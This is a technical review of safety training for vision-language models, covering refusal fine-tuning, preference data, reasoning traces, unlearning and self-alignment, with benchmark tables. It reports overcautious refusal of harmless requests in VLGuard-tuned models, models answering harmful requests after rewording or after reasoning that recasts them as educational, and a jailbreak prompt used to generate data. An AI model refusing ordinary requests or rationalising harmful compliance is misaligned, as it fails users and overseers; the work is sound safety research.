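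The study turned three existing test sets into 15,401 matched pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share an image and a harmful purpose, but one is a question and the other is an instruction to locate something in the image. In one example, the user wants to know which part of a room someone could use to inject drugs without staff noticing. The model refused to answer the question but drew a box around a suitable area when asked to locate one.

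All five models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused less often when asked to point than when asked a question. For directly harmful requests, they refused an average of 62.9% of the questions and 19.4% of the pointing requests. The averages were 75.9% for questions and 16.7% for pointing when requests relied on social stereotypes, and 43.8% and 12.7% when requests would have a robot cause harm. A difference remained even when the system prompt included an instruction to refuse dangerous requests.

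Fine-tuning nearly worked. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the training data consisted of 120 refusals, 1,400 harmless requests close to the sensitive topics, and 1,548 ordinary pointing examples. The original model wrote the answers to the 1,400 harmless requests, and a filter kept only the correct ones. Refusals made up 4% of the data, compared with a quarter in post-hoc VLGuard tuning. The table gives the results in percent for the version that refuses in plain text.

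| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B before | After | VisionReasoner-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm, questions refused | 78.0 | 92.9 | 41.0 | 94.8 |
| Direct harm, pointing refused | 9.7 | 96.5 | 3.9 | 97.4 |
| Stereotypes, questions refused | 88.8 | 93.0 | 86.1 | 96.6 |
| Stereotypes, pointing refused | 15.0 | 92.8 | 0.6 | 95.8 |
| Robot safety, questions refused | 45.7 | 79.9 | 20.1 | 89.0 |
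| Robot safety, pointing refused | 4.9 | 68.9 | 3.0 | 85.4 |
| MOSSBench, harmless requests refused | 15.3 | 24.7 | 2.3 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary pointing, success rate | 65.5 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 64.1 |

The robot requests are the hardest test because the training data contained nothing from that domain. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97% of the pointing requests that would harm a person, but only 59% of those that would damage the robot and 64% of those that would damage property. These results are stronger evidence of generalisation than those for the missing privacy category in VLGuard, since the requests come from a separate source. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash converted the requests, filtered the training answers and judged the results, so any bias in how it identifies refusals would affect all three steps.

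Training Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful questions did not teach it to refuse harmful pointing requests. When its training data contained refusals only in question form, it refused between 0% and 3% of those requests, fewer than before training. The run's 20 refusals were enough to raise the refusal rate for questions on two of the three tests, but its data also included all 1,548 ordinary pointing examples, each with a normal answer. The text-only runs by Zong and colleagues had the same flaw. Their training data showed no refusals of requests with images, and the model kept complying with those requests.

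The reverse, training with refusals only in pointing form, worked better. The model refused over 90% of harmful pointing requests in the direct-harm and stereotype tests, and it also refused more harmful questions. But this data had no harmless questions to balance the refusals, and the model refused 55% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench. When the researchers left out the harmless sensitive requests too, that figure rose to 91.3%. Developers therefore seem to need training examples of both refusals and normal answers in each format the model will use.

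These results concern training data and do not test LoRA, which the paper never mentions. The researchers froze the visual encoder and projection layer and trained the language model at a learning rate of 0.00002. LLaVA's developers used the same rate to update the whole language model, and it is a tenth of the LoRA rate in the VLGuard experiments. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on VLGuard, so it might well do so here, but confirming this would require training on the same data mixture with both methods.

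## What do preference data and reasoning traces add?

Supervised safety fine-tuning raises the probability of one approved answer per request. Preference data add a worse answer to the same request, so training can also make that answer less likely. Reasoning traces lengthen the approved answer, so the model learns to write out why a request is dangerous before it responds. Both could help models tuned on VLGuard, which remained vulnerable to some attacks and refused harmless requests more often.

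### Learning from pairs

A preference example has a prompt x (an image and a question), a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs with the loss

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x))])

- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each log ratio therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability.
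- β is a constant, often 0.1. A smaller β requires a wider gap between the two answers before the loss becomes small.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 15. The bracket is then 20, and with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(2), or about 0.13. The factor that scales the pair's gradient also falls to about a quarter of its initial value, so training concentrates on pairs that the model does not yet separate well.

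The DPO loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's log-probability rises relative to the rejected answer's. Lowering the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected answer's by 25 gives the same loss as raising the preferred answer's by 20 and leaving the other unchanged. DPO can therefore suppress harmful answers directly, as unlearning does.

LoRA saves memory here because switching off the adapter restores the starting model, which can serve as the reference. Full fine-tuning needs a second copy of the weights, which takes another 14 GB for a 7B model.

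Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has two stages. The developer first uses the pairs to train a reward model to score the preferred answer to a request higher than the rejected one. The vision-language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and small updates make the high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving away from the reference model discourages strange text that happens to score well. PPO takes more computation than DPO because the model has to generate answers throughout training, but the model learns from its own current mistakes rather than from answers that other models wrote.

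### SPA-VL and its LoRA experiment

Zhang and colleagues built SPA-VL, a dataset of about 100,000 preference pairs, without human annotators. They searched a large web collection for images in 53 categories of harm. Gemini 1.0 wrote an easy question about each image, then turned it into a harder question and a harder statement. This step required a jailbreak prompt because Gemini normally avoids writing harmful requests. Twelve models answered the questions, and GPT-4V compared two answers at a time, choosing the less harmful one, or the more helpful one if they were equally harmless. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept only consistent choices.

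Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces an example from the project's documentation, a question about the race of a person in a picture. The preferred answer is that the model cannot determine race from an image, and the rejected one names a race. Many pairs differ more in quality than in safety. An automatic classifier rated 42% of the rejected answers and 12% of the preferred ones as unsafe.

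The researchers used LoRA at rank 256 to train LLaVA-1.5 on 30,000 pairs. The table compares the 7B results with those from full fine-tuning on the same amount of data, and gives attack success rates in percent.

| Training | MM-SafetyBench, average | AdvBench | AdvBench with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.54 | 98.08 | 99.81 |
| DPO, LoRA | 9.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DPO, full fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
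| PPO, LoRA | 8.48 | 55.38 | 85.00 |
| PPO, full fine-tuning | 0.74 | 0.58 | 3.27 |

LoRA matched full fine-tuning on VLGuard, but here it did much worse, except with DPO on AdvBench. The training settings are a likely reason. For PPO, the LoRA learning rate was only twice the rate for full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a rate at least ten times as high. For DPO, the LoRA rate was a reasonable 20 times as high, but LoRA used batches of 64 pairs and full fine-tuning used batches of 8. One pass over the data gave LoRA about 470 steps and full fine-tuning 3,750. Zhang and colleagues say they chose settings to validate the dataset, not to get the best performance.

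Full fine-tuning also updated the projection layer, but this explains little of the gap. When the researchers froze that layer in the DPO run, the MM-SafetyBench rate was still only 1.64%. The 13B model did better with LoRA and DPO, reaching 2.98% on MM-SafetyBench.

The small advantage of PPO over DPO with LoRA on MM-SafetyBench is weak evidence that PPO is safer. All the rates for the benchmark's four versions are multiples of 1/168, which suggests that the researchers used 168 questions per version instead of the full 1,680. If so, the two 7B models differ by only 9 unsafe answers out of 672.

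DPO runs on about 10,000 preference pairs led researchers to conclude that the model has to see both good and bad answers. When both answers in each pair came from the three safest models, the trained model still answered 32.5% of plain AdvBench requests. The rate was 9.0% with pairs from the five least safe models and 0.6% with pairs from all twelve. Using all twelve models may also have helped by adding variety in style.

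Preference training seems to damage general ability less than VLGuard does. In an early version of the paper, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 65.0% over eight image tests before safety training, 61.5% after VLGuard, 63.0% after DPO on 30,000 pairs and 64.7% after PPO. But these tests do not measure over-refusal, and the paper's examples show signs of it. The DPO model refused to give any information about illicit substances when asked which illegal drugs do the most lasting damage. Its reply to a question about what to do for a dog that had eaten some pretzels began with an apology and a refusal to advise, followed by some advice.

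### Why one baseline is 98% and another 6%

Before safety training, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 98.08% of plain harmful requests from AdvBench in tests by Zhang and colleagues, but only 6.45% in tests by Zong and colleagues.

Zong and colleagues sent text-only requests and set the temperature to 0 to remove randomness from the answers. If a model had no default system prompt, they used one that describes a helpful and polite assistant. They scored the answers by phrase matching, while Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and do not report a system prompt.

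The difference in judges cannot account for a gap of 92 points. More than 93% of the answers that Zong and colleagues collected contained a refusal phrase, so GPT-4 would have had to count nearly all of these answers as harmful to produce the gap. But the scoring that Zhang and colleagues used could clearly recognise refusals, since it gave the DPO model a rate of 0% and LLaVA-1.6-34B a rate of 5.58%. LLaVA-1.5-7B must therefore have written different answers in the two tests.

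This points to a difference in the input. Zhang and colleagues may have supplied an image, since even a blank one made this model far less safe in the experiment by Liu, Shang and colleagues. The prompt format may also have differed. LLaVA was trained on conversations with a system prompt and speaker labels, so a script that omits these gives the model unfamiliar input. The published details do not establish either cause.

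Results on MM-SafetyBench also conflict. Zhang and colleagues found LLaVA-1.5-7B unsafe on 34.5% of the text-only questions and 22.6% of those with the key phrase written in an image. Liu and colleagues, who made the test, found that writing the phrase in an image raised the unsafe rate by more than 30 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues, using phrase matching, measured an unsafe rate of 96.4% for the same model, compared with Zhang and colleagues' average of 20.5%. In the SPA-VL evaluation, GPT-4 saw only the answers, so it could have missed those that were harmful only in the context of the question.

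AdvBench rates were higher in the SPA-VL tests than elsewhere and MM-SafetyBench rates were lower, so no single correction would make the papers comparable. Both tuned models refused almost every plain request, although the rate fell from 98% to 0% in the SPA-VL tests and only from 6.45% to 0.19% for VLGuard with LoRA. The suffix results are a little more informative. DPO with LoRA cut the rate from 99.8% to zero, while VLGuard with LoRA cut it from 78.3% to 12.3%. This favours preference training, since it started from the worse position, but it also used about ten times as many safety examples. Running both groups' released models through the same script would be a fairer test.

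### Why reasoning might help, and why it might not

A plain refusal shows a model what to write but not which detail made the request dangerous. That detail can be hard to find when the image and the text are harmless on their own. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models that reason before they answer are better at finding it.

On three jailbreak tests, including FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, attack success was about 11.5 points higher on average in reasoning models than in the models they were built on. Some reasoning models were safer than their base models on SIUO, where the danger comes from combining a harmless image with harmless text. Kimi-VL-Thinking, for example, scored 35.9% for safety, compared with 25.0% for its base model.

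A model can reason safely and still give an unsafe answer. On FigStep, QVQ-Preview wrote a safe reasoning trace followed by an unsafe answer in 46.6% of cases. Other traces identified the harmful intent but then recast the request as educational or humorous, and the model complied. Safety training therefore has to teach the model to act on safe reasoning as well as produce it.

### The same requests with reasons instead of refusals

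Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of reasoning as training data in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*. They kept VLGuard's images and instructions but replaced the answers to its 2,000 unsafe examples with new ones written by a larger model, InternVL2.5-78B. The new answers analyse why the input is unsafe and then give a safe response.

MSSBench tests whether a model uses the image to judge a request. It pairs each harmless-sounding question with one image that makes it safe and another that makes it dangerous. The table shows the percentage of correct responses in each situation and on MMT-Bench, a general test with several images per question.

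| Model | Safety answers | MSSBench, safe | MSSBench, dangerous | MMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 99.2 | 5.0 | 62.9 |
| | Plain refusals | 64.4 | 62.1 | 45.8 |
| | Reasoning | 91.2 | 23.0 | 61.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | None | 99.7 | 3.0 | 60.7 |
| | Plain refusals | 63.3 | 60.3 | 58.7 |
| | Reasoning | 88.3 | 35.4 | 59.7 |

Reasoning preserved general ability much better in Qwen2-VL and slightly better in InternVL2.5, and it helped both models handle far more of the safe situations correctly. It barely weakened safety on FigStep, where attack success stayed below 1%.

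Reasoning mostly made the models less cautious, which helped in the safe situations and hurt in the dangerous ones. It did not make them better at telling the two situations apart. A model that always answers, or always refuses, would average 50% over the two MSSBench columns. InternVL2.5 averaged about 62% with either plain refusals or reasoning, and Qwen2-VL fell from 63% with plain refusals to 57% with reasoning.

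Part of what the models learned from plain refusals was to refuse more often when a prompt included any image. After this training, Qwen2-VL refused 42% of the safe MSSBench instructions when they came with a white image and 18% when they came without one.

Ding and colleagues concluded that VLGuard's images were too simple to teach visual reasoning, so they built the Multi-Image Safety dataset. Each example combines two images with a text that refers to both. In one case, pictures of a camera and a bedroom together imply illegal surveillance. Language models wrote the requests, Stable Diffusion generated the pictures, and people and GPT-4o filtered the results. InternVL2.5-78B again wrote the answers, each of which contains a description of the images, an inference about the intent that connects them and then a safe response.

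The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 of these examples and 500 ordinary ones. InternVL2.5-8B became much safer on several tests, and its average accuracy on five general tests rose by 0.83%. The text in the training examples carries some dangerous intent, while the test text is neutral, so the test requires some generalisation. But the same process generated most of both sets. The new dataset also changed the images, requests and answers together, so its results cannot isolate the effect of the reasoning.

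### Where the reasoning comes from

Lou and colleagues took requests and short answers from VLGuard and SPA-VL and used DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, to add reasoning meant to connect the details of each request to the approved answer. They chose it because multimodal reasoning models were often unsafe and the reasoning of commercial models was hidden. DeepSeek-R1 was given captions and a set of safety guidelines but not the images, so it could not point out a danger that a caption had missed. A filter removed weak traces.

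*MSR-Align*, another dataset, bases its reasoning on explicit policy rules, so that the model learns which rule applies as well as what looks harmful. *MSR-Align* (2025) reports that fine-tuning several open models on the dataset made them more robust to attacks through text and images while preserving or improving general reasoning.

In *SaFeR-ToolKit*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) compared VLGuard, SPA-VL, the Think-in-Safety data and their own dataset by training Qwen2.5-VL on each.

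### Supervised, preference and reinforcement stages in turn

SaFeR-ToolKit breaks the reasoning into named steps, called virtual tools, to make safety decisions easy to inspect. Each tool is a label followed by text that the model writes, and no outside program runs. The model uses perception tools to describe the image, reasoning tools to assess intent and risk, and decision tools to choose how to respond. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the example traces for requests from SPA-VL, BeaverTails-V and other datasets.

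Training has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 traces teaches the format and basic use of the tools.
2. DPO on 18,654 pairs contrasts good traces with damaged ones, which may skip a necessary tool, invent image content or contradict themselves.
3. Reinforcement learning with GRPO has the model write four responses to each of 6,000 new prompts. Responses that score above the group's average become more likely.

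The reward in the third stage is 0.1 for the correct format, up to 0.2 for using enough different tools, and up to 0.7 for content, as judged by Qwen3-VL-32B. A response with a safety score below 0.6 out of 1 earns less than 0.084 for content, however helpful it is.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Safety and helpfulness are the percentages of answers that received the top mark from GPT-5-mini, averaged over five safety tests. General accuracy is an average over five other tests.

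| Training | Safety | Helpfulness | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 52.9 | 66.4 |
| VLGuard | 68.7 | 8.4 | 52.0 |
| SPA-VL | 63.0 | 51.2 | 63.6 |
| Think-in-Safety | 81.0 | 61.5 | 57.4 |
| SaFeR-ToolKit, supervised stage | 73.2 | 61.6 | 66.8 |
| Supervised and DPO | 77.0 | 73.2 | 66.2 |
| Supervised and GRPO | 84.4 | 76.1 | 66.1 |
| All three stages | 86.3 | 80.8 | 66.8 |

Training on preference pairs from SPA-VL avoided VLGuard's collapse in helpfulness, but it raised safety less. On MSSBench, the share of top safety marks fell from 25.4% to 23.4% after SPA-VL training. Training on the Think-in-Safety data raised it to 66.9%. VLGuard training raised it to 77.6%, but scored only 12.0% for helpfulness, which again suggests indiscriminate refusal.

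After supervised training alone, SaFeR-ToolKit was no more helpful than Think-in-Safety and was less safe, though it preserved general accuracy far better. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then made it the safer of the two. DPO also helped, mainly by improving helpfulness, but it added less when GRPO followed.

The comparison favours SaFeR-ToolKit in several ways. Its training data include requests from SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V, whose test splits are two of the five safety tests, and a third is the paper's own test set. SaFeR-ToolKit also uses ten times as many examples as VLGuard and a much newer teacher. VLGuard's helpfulness score may be misleading because most requests in some of these tests are harmful, and a short refusal is unlikely to get the top mark for helpfulness even when refusing is correct. If Xu and colleagues trained on VLGuard without ordinary examples, that could also explain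 part of its poor result.

Experiments on the smaller 3B model are better controlled. After supervised training without tools, 40.1% of its answers got the top safety mark, compared with 65.9% after training with all three kinds of tool. Helpfulness was nearly the same. Written-out reasoning therefore seems to improve safety in this setup. The perception tools contributed little, since training with only the reasoning and decision tools gave 64.7%, with slightly higher helpfulness.

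In the GRPO stage, the 3B model's safety score rose from 70.8% to 82.3% when the reward covered only the format and quality of the response. Adding rewards for the number and quality of tools raised safety to 84.4% and helpfulness from 62.7% to 71.1%. Most of the safety gain in this stage therefore came without rewarding tool use.

Xu and colleagues updated all the language model's weights in the supervised and DPO stages, so their results do not show how well LoRA would learn such traces. Safety traces are much longer than one-line refusals, but LoRA probably has enough capacity for them. At 1 bit per token, 6,000 traces of 500 tokens would need about 3 million bits, which even a rank-1 adapter on all linear layers of a 7B model can hold. LoRA's weak PPO result on SPA-VL suggests that the learning rate deserves more attention.

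## Do the trained models recognise harm or surface cues?

A low attack success rate shows that a model refuses harmful requests, but not which feature of those requests leads it to refuse. If the harmful requests in a training set also share an irrelevant feature, the model can lower its loss by learning that feature instead of the harm. Such a link between an irrelevant feature and the desired output is a spurious correlation. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that sorts films by genre using the colours of their posters.

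### One cause, two kinds of error

The main criticism of safety instruction tuning is that it teaches models to rely on surface cues instead of recognising harm. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the first words of the instructions in VLGuard. One word opens more than 80% of the harmless instructions, which come with ordinary answers. Another opens only harmful instructions, which come with refusals. A model can therefore often predict from the first word alone whether the target answer is a refusal. Zong and colleagues had paired each harmless image with both kinds of instruction so that the model would have to use the text, but the model can do so by relying on differences in wording rather than meaning.

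If a model relies on this shortcut, we would expect it to answer harmful requests whose opening words are linked to answers in the training data, and to refuse harmless requests whose opening words are linked to refusals. Chen and colleagues found both errors in models tuned on VLGuard. After small changes of wording that kept the meaning, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused, and refused most of the harmless ones they had previously answered. Making such a model more or less cautious overall would reduce one error and increase the other.

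Several checks support this explanation. Rewordings without the critical opening had little effect. In the examples analysed, hiding the opening word shifted the probability of a refusal in the predicted direction. Adding noise, blur or colour changes to the images moved the error rates by less than one percentage point, so the cue is in the text.

The opening that led VLGuard models to answer had the opposite effect on a LLaVA-1.5 model trained with PPO on SPA-VL, raising its refusals of harmless questions from about 39% to 79%. This suggests that the training data determine the word's effect. The explanation is less precise for SPA-VL, though, because the opening is common there in questions with both kinds of answer.

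VLGuard's own test set could not reveal that a model relied on a surface cue, because GPT-4V wrote the instructions for both training and testing, so the same cue works in both. After post-hoc LoRA, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 3.4% of VLGuard's harmless requests. It refused 62.3% of SPA-VL's harmless requests, up from 15.5% before the tuning, without any rewording of the requests.

Text-only models have a related weakness. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that they rely on links between sentence structure and topic, and that this reliance can weaken refusals.

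### Does the model learn anything about harm?

Results on XSTest give some evidence that the trained model recognises harm, because the test's harmful and harmless prompts share most of their wording. In experiments by Zong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 95.0% of the harmful prompts and 22.8% of the harmless ones after post-hoc LoRA. A model that relied only on a prompt's opening could not tell the two kinds apart so well.

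The original model could already tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, refusing 73.5% of the harmful prompts and 8.8% of the harmless ones. The separation measure from the blank-image study, z(H) − z(F), rises from 1.98 before tuning to 2.39 after it, while the threshold for refusing falls from 0.36 to −0.45. Tuning therefore mainly made the model more likely to refuse. With only 450 prompts, the small gain in separation could be due to chance.

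A strong surface cue can also affect refusals more than the harm in a request does. When Chen and colleagues gave each harmful VLGuard request an opening associated with harmless requests, and vice versa, the post-hoc LoRA model refused 76% of the harmful requests and 95% of the harmless ones.

### Unlearning without refusals

Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning as a remedy. Unlike the version by Chakraborty and colleagues, theirs needs no refusals as targets, so the data cannot link an opening to an apology. They test two methods, both with a loss of the form

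loss = L_forget + γ L_retain

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) takes the DPO loss and drops the preferred answer:

L_forget = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(x) / π_ref(x)))

Here x is a harmful example, and π and π_ref mean the same as in DPO. Training lowers the loss by making π(x) smaller. With β = 0.6, the value in these experiments, the loss starts at about 2.31. Once the log probability of x has fallen by 5, the loss is 0.16, and the gradient with respect to that log probability is about a tenth of its initial size. The gradient therefore shrinks as the example becomes improbable, whereas in the unlearning loss of Chakraborty and colleagues it stays constant, which risks damaging the rest of the model.

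Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the hidden states instead:

L_forget = ‖M(x) − c·v‖²

M(x) stands for the hidden states in layers 4 to 6, v is a random vector, and c is a constant, set to 10. Training moves the hidden states for harmful examples towards this random target, so the later layers have little information from which to produce an answer. Neither RMU nor NPO uses refusals, but the harmful examples for RMU include harmful answers that LLaVA had given, whereas those for NPO contain only the questions and images.

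L_retain preserves normal behaviour on LLaVA's instruction data and VLGuard's harmless pairs. It combines the ordinary fine-tuning loss with a term specific to each method. For RMU, this term keeps the hidden states close to their original values. Without the ordinary loss, training was often unstable, and some models collapsed.

The researchers trained the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA at rank 256. The table gives the 7B results with LoRA, in percent. Accuracy is the average over four visual question-answering tests.

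| Training | Harmful answered | Harmful answered, reworded | Harmless refused | Harmless refused, reworded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.72 | 95.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 64.70 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.23 | 51.81 | 3.41 | 95.14 | 63.85 |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.45 | 69.23 | 3.05 | 89.93 | 64.05 |
| NPO | 4.56 | 18.29 | 2.69 | 11.01 | 63.07 |
| RMU | 3.87 | 11.14 | 1.25 | 4.84 | 62.45 |

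A reworded harmful request counts as answered if any of three attempts succeeds. The extra attempts explain part of the increase in the share of requests answered, since that share rose even for the original model.

The paper's headline gains are cuts of up to 60.27% in attack success and over 84.20% in needless refusals. Both figures are percentage-point differences between RMU and supervised tuning on reworded requests, with full fine-tuning. Attack success was 69.23% after post-hoc tuning of the 13B model and 8.96% after RMU. Needless refusals were 91.76% after mixed tuning of the 7B model and 7.56% after RMU. With LoRA, the largest differences were 58.1 points for attack success and 90.3 points for needless refusals.

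On requests with their original wording, unlearning was slightly less safe than supervised tuning. With LoRA, RMU also lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, while supervised tuning lowered it by less than one. With full fine-tuning, using a tenth of the safety data restored the original accuracy, but the RMU model then answered 22% of reworded harmful requests, up from 10%.

### Is the unlearned model safe for the right reason?

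With LoRA and the original wording, the RMU model refused only 5% of harmful requests and gave irrelevant replies to 91%, while the NPO model refused 47% and gave irrelevant replies to 49%. RMU's low attack success rate therefore does not mean that the model recognises harmful requests and declines them. A user who describes a dangerous plan to the RMU model will usually get neither an explanation nor a warning.

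The scoring may also make unlearning look better than it is. Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged whether each non-refusal was relevant, and it was instructed to look for detail, organisation and correct grammar, not harm. A crude but harmful reply could therefore be marked irrelevant. On harmless requests, the test counted only refusals, so the table does not show whether an unlearned model gives irrelevant replies to reworded harmless requests. The accuracy tests would catch widespread damage, but their questions were not reworded.

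Removing the refusals also leaves the correlation in the data, because the harmful examples to forget and the harmless ones to retain still have different openings. The model could learn to give irrelevant replies after one opening and normal answers after another. The smaller increases in error after rewording are consistent with a weaker version of the same shortcut.

### Over-refusal in a newer model

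Rong and colleagues provide independent evidence of over-refusal that does not rely on rewording. They trained Qwen3-VL-Thinking on VLGuard and on the Think-in-Safety reasoning data, then tested it on MOSSBench's 300 harmless requests. The table also includes their own method, SafeGRPO. General accuracy is the average of five tests, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | 8B: harmless refused | 8B: general accuracy | 4B: harmless refused | 4B: general accuracy |
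|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.00 | 77.98 | 27.00 | 76.27 |
| VLGuard | 95.00 | 16.94 | 98.33 | 16.55 |
| Think-in-Safety | 64.00 | 52.02 | 68.67 | 58.74 |
| SafeGRPO | 20.00 | 78.75 | 24.33 | 78.10 |

Adding reasoning to the training answers reduced the damage but left over-refusal at about 2.5 to 3 times its original rate. The over-refusal could come from a cue in the wording, a cue in the pictures or a general shift towards refusing, and the results don't show which.

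The training settings probably made the problem worse. Three passes over VLGuard's 3,023 pairs in batches of eight take about 1,100 gradient steps, while the post-hoc recipe takes fewer than 200. Both supervised runs used full fine-tuning and apparently no ordinary examples, so neither tests the LoRA recipe.

SafeGRPO drew most of its 3,000 training requests from VLGuard and SPA-VL, yet it did not increase over-refusal. The model must label the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe before it answers. Its reward is

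reward = format × (0.5 × labels + 0.5 × behaviour)

The format term is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The label term is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. The behaviour term is 1 only if that label is right and the model refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one. The model therefore gets at most half the reward for refusing a harmless request, whereas supervised tuning on refusals does not directly penalise this error. GPT-5 also relabelled the requests, and the researchers removed uncertain cases, so cleaner data may explain some of the improvement.

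### What better data and tests can fix

Adding more ordinary examples to the training data can make a model less inclined to refuse in general, but it probably won't break a specific link between a cue and refusal unless the examples include harmless requests with that cue. Zong and colleagues found that adding ordinary examples greatly reduced over-refusal on XSTest. But the models in *Safety Mirage* already had such examples in their training data, and even in mixed tuning, where VLGuard is less than 0.5% of the data, the LoRA model refused 89.93% of the reworded harmless requests.

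Training on harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones can discourage a model from refusing because of surface cues. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Qwen3-VL-8B trained without such examples refused at least 99.8% of harmful pointing requests, but also every harmless pointing request in the social-bias test. With them, it refused 1.3% of those harmless requests. The researchers also examined the model's hidden states along a direction that separates typical harmful text prompts from harmless ones. After the full training, harmful requests moved towards the harmful end, while matched harmless requests stayed near the harmless end. This is consistent with the model recognising harm better, although the shift could also reflect a greater readiness to refuse.

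In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) systematically choose harmless training examples for text-only reasoning models. They hide each word of a harmful request in turn and measure how much the log probability of the refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests containing the most influential words, and DeepSeek-R1 answers them. The complete method reduced over-refusal by more than 58% in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. It also trains the model to respond consistently when the chat formatting is hidden, so the harmless examples may not account for the whole improvement.

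Developers can look for skewed wording before training. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, define a spurious token as one that leaves unusually little uncertainty about the label. For an opening word that comes with a refusal in a share p of cases, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

About two thirds of VLGuard's pairs are refusals, so an instruction opening that gave no clue to the response would leave 0.92 bits of uncertainty about whether it is a refusal. An opening followed by a refusal in 95% of cases leaves only 0.29 bits. The developer could then rewrite some instructions so that refusals are about equally common after each opening.

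*Safety Mirage* does not test supervised tuning on a version of VLGuard in which harmful and harmless requests have the same openings. The paper shows that unlearning resists rewording better than supervised tuning on skewed data, but supervised tuning on balanced data might do as well without the irrelevant replies. A fair test would phrase each request in several ways, give both kinds of request the same openings, and count irrelevant replies separately. Having the model write its own training answers is another possible remedy, but this alone does not balance the wording of the requests.

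### Is LoRA part of the problem?

The skewed openings, the missing harmless counterparts and the similarity between training and test instructions are problems with the data. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, models trained with full fine-tuning learned the same shortcut as those trained with LoRA. For reworded harmful requests, the attack success rate was higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning in both 7B comparisons and lower in both 13B comparisons. Rates of needless refusal after rewording differed by less than five points in all four comparisons. These results give no reason to expect full fine-tuning to solve the problem.

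Mateos Salles and colleagues make a stronger case against LoRA, though they studied text classification rather than refusals. They inserted a date into film reviews of one class in the training data. After LoRA training at rank 64, a model assigned 24,686 of 25,000 test reviews to that class when each contained a date. The effect of rank depended on how strong the cue was. With a single inserted token, models trained at higher ranks relied on it more. With many inserted tokens, the accuracy gap between reviews with and without them fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64 in the smallest model. In Llama-3-8B, the gap was below one point at every rank.

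*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a later thesis, adds results for full fine-tuning. The gap was 4.6 points in the smallest model, less than with LoRA at any rank. In OpenELM-3B, it was 14.8 points, compared with 1.2 to 8.6 for LoRA with many inserted tokens. Low-rank updates can therefore strengthen or weaken a shortcut, but models can also learn one through full fine-tuning. CLIP largely resisted inserted cues during LoRA training, which the thesis attributes to CLIP's loss, which matches images with captions. LLaVA's safety fine-tuning uses a different loss and doesn't have that protection.

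## Can a model write its own safety training data?

With enough guidance, a vision-language model can write refusals good enough to train on. Self-alignment is safety training on examples that the model generates under guidance, without a stronger teacher or human-written answers. In the most detailed test so far, it lowered attack success about as much as training on a teacher's answers. The self-aligned model refused fewer harmless requests than the teacher-trained one, but still far more than it had before training.

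### Guidance that training makes unnecessary

The idea comes from work on text-only models. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues started with LLaMA-65B, which had not been trained as an assistant. They wrote 16 principles, including one to discourage illegal or harmful activity, and five worked examples in which an assistant notes the relevant principles before answering. With these in its prompt, the model answered thousands of requests, most of which it had also written.

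The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the requests and answers, leaving out the principles and the notes. The trained model followed the principles without having them in its prompt, and scored higher on alignment tests than the original did with the long prompt. People wrote fewer than 300 lines of the material.

*SAFER-INSTRUCT* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) automated the creation of preference data, though its method is only loosely self-alignment. A fine-tuned LLaMA was given harmful texts, such as hate speech, and generated requests that could have led to them. Each text became the rejected answer to its request, and the preferred answer was either a GPT-4 response or a fixed apology.

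General principles may add little to a model that already has safety training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, tried two versions of the 2023 recipe on Qwen3-8B. Neither raised its score of 72.6%, which averages how often it handled harmful prompts safely and how often it answered harmless ones. They then had the model write its own guideline from a few labelled prompts and revise it after seeing its mistakes. With the best version of the guideline in its prompt, the model scored 96.0%. After LoRA training on the answers it gave with the guideline, it scored 14 points above its original score without the guideline in its prompt.

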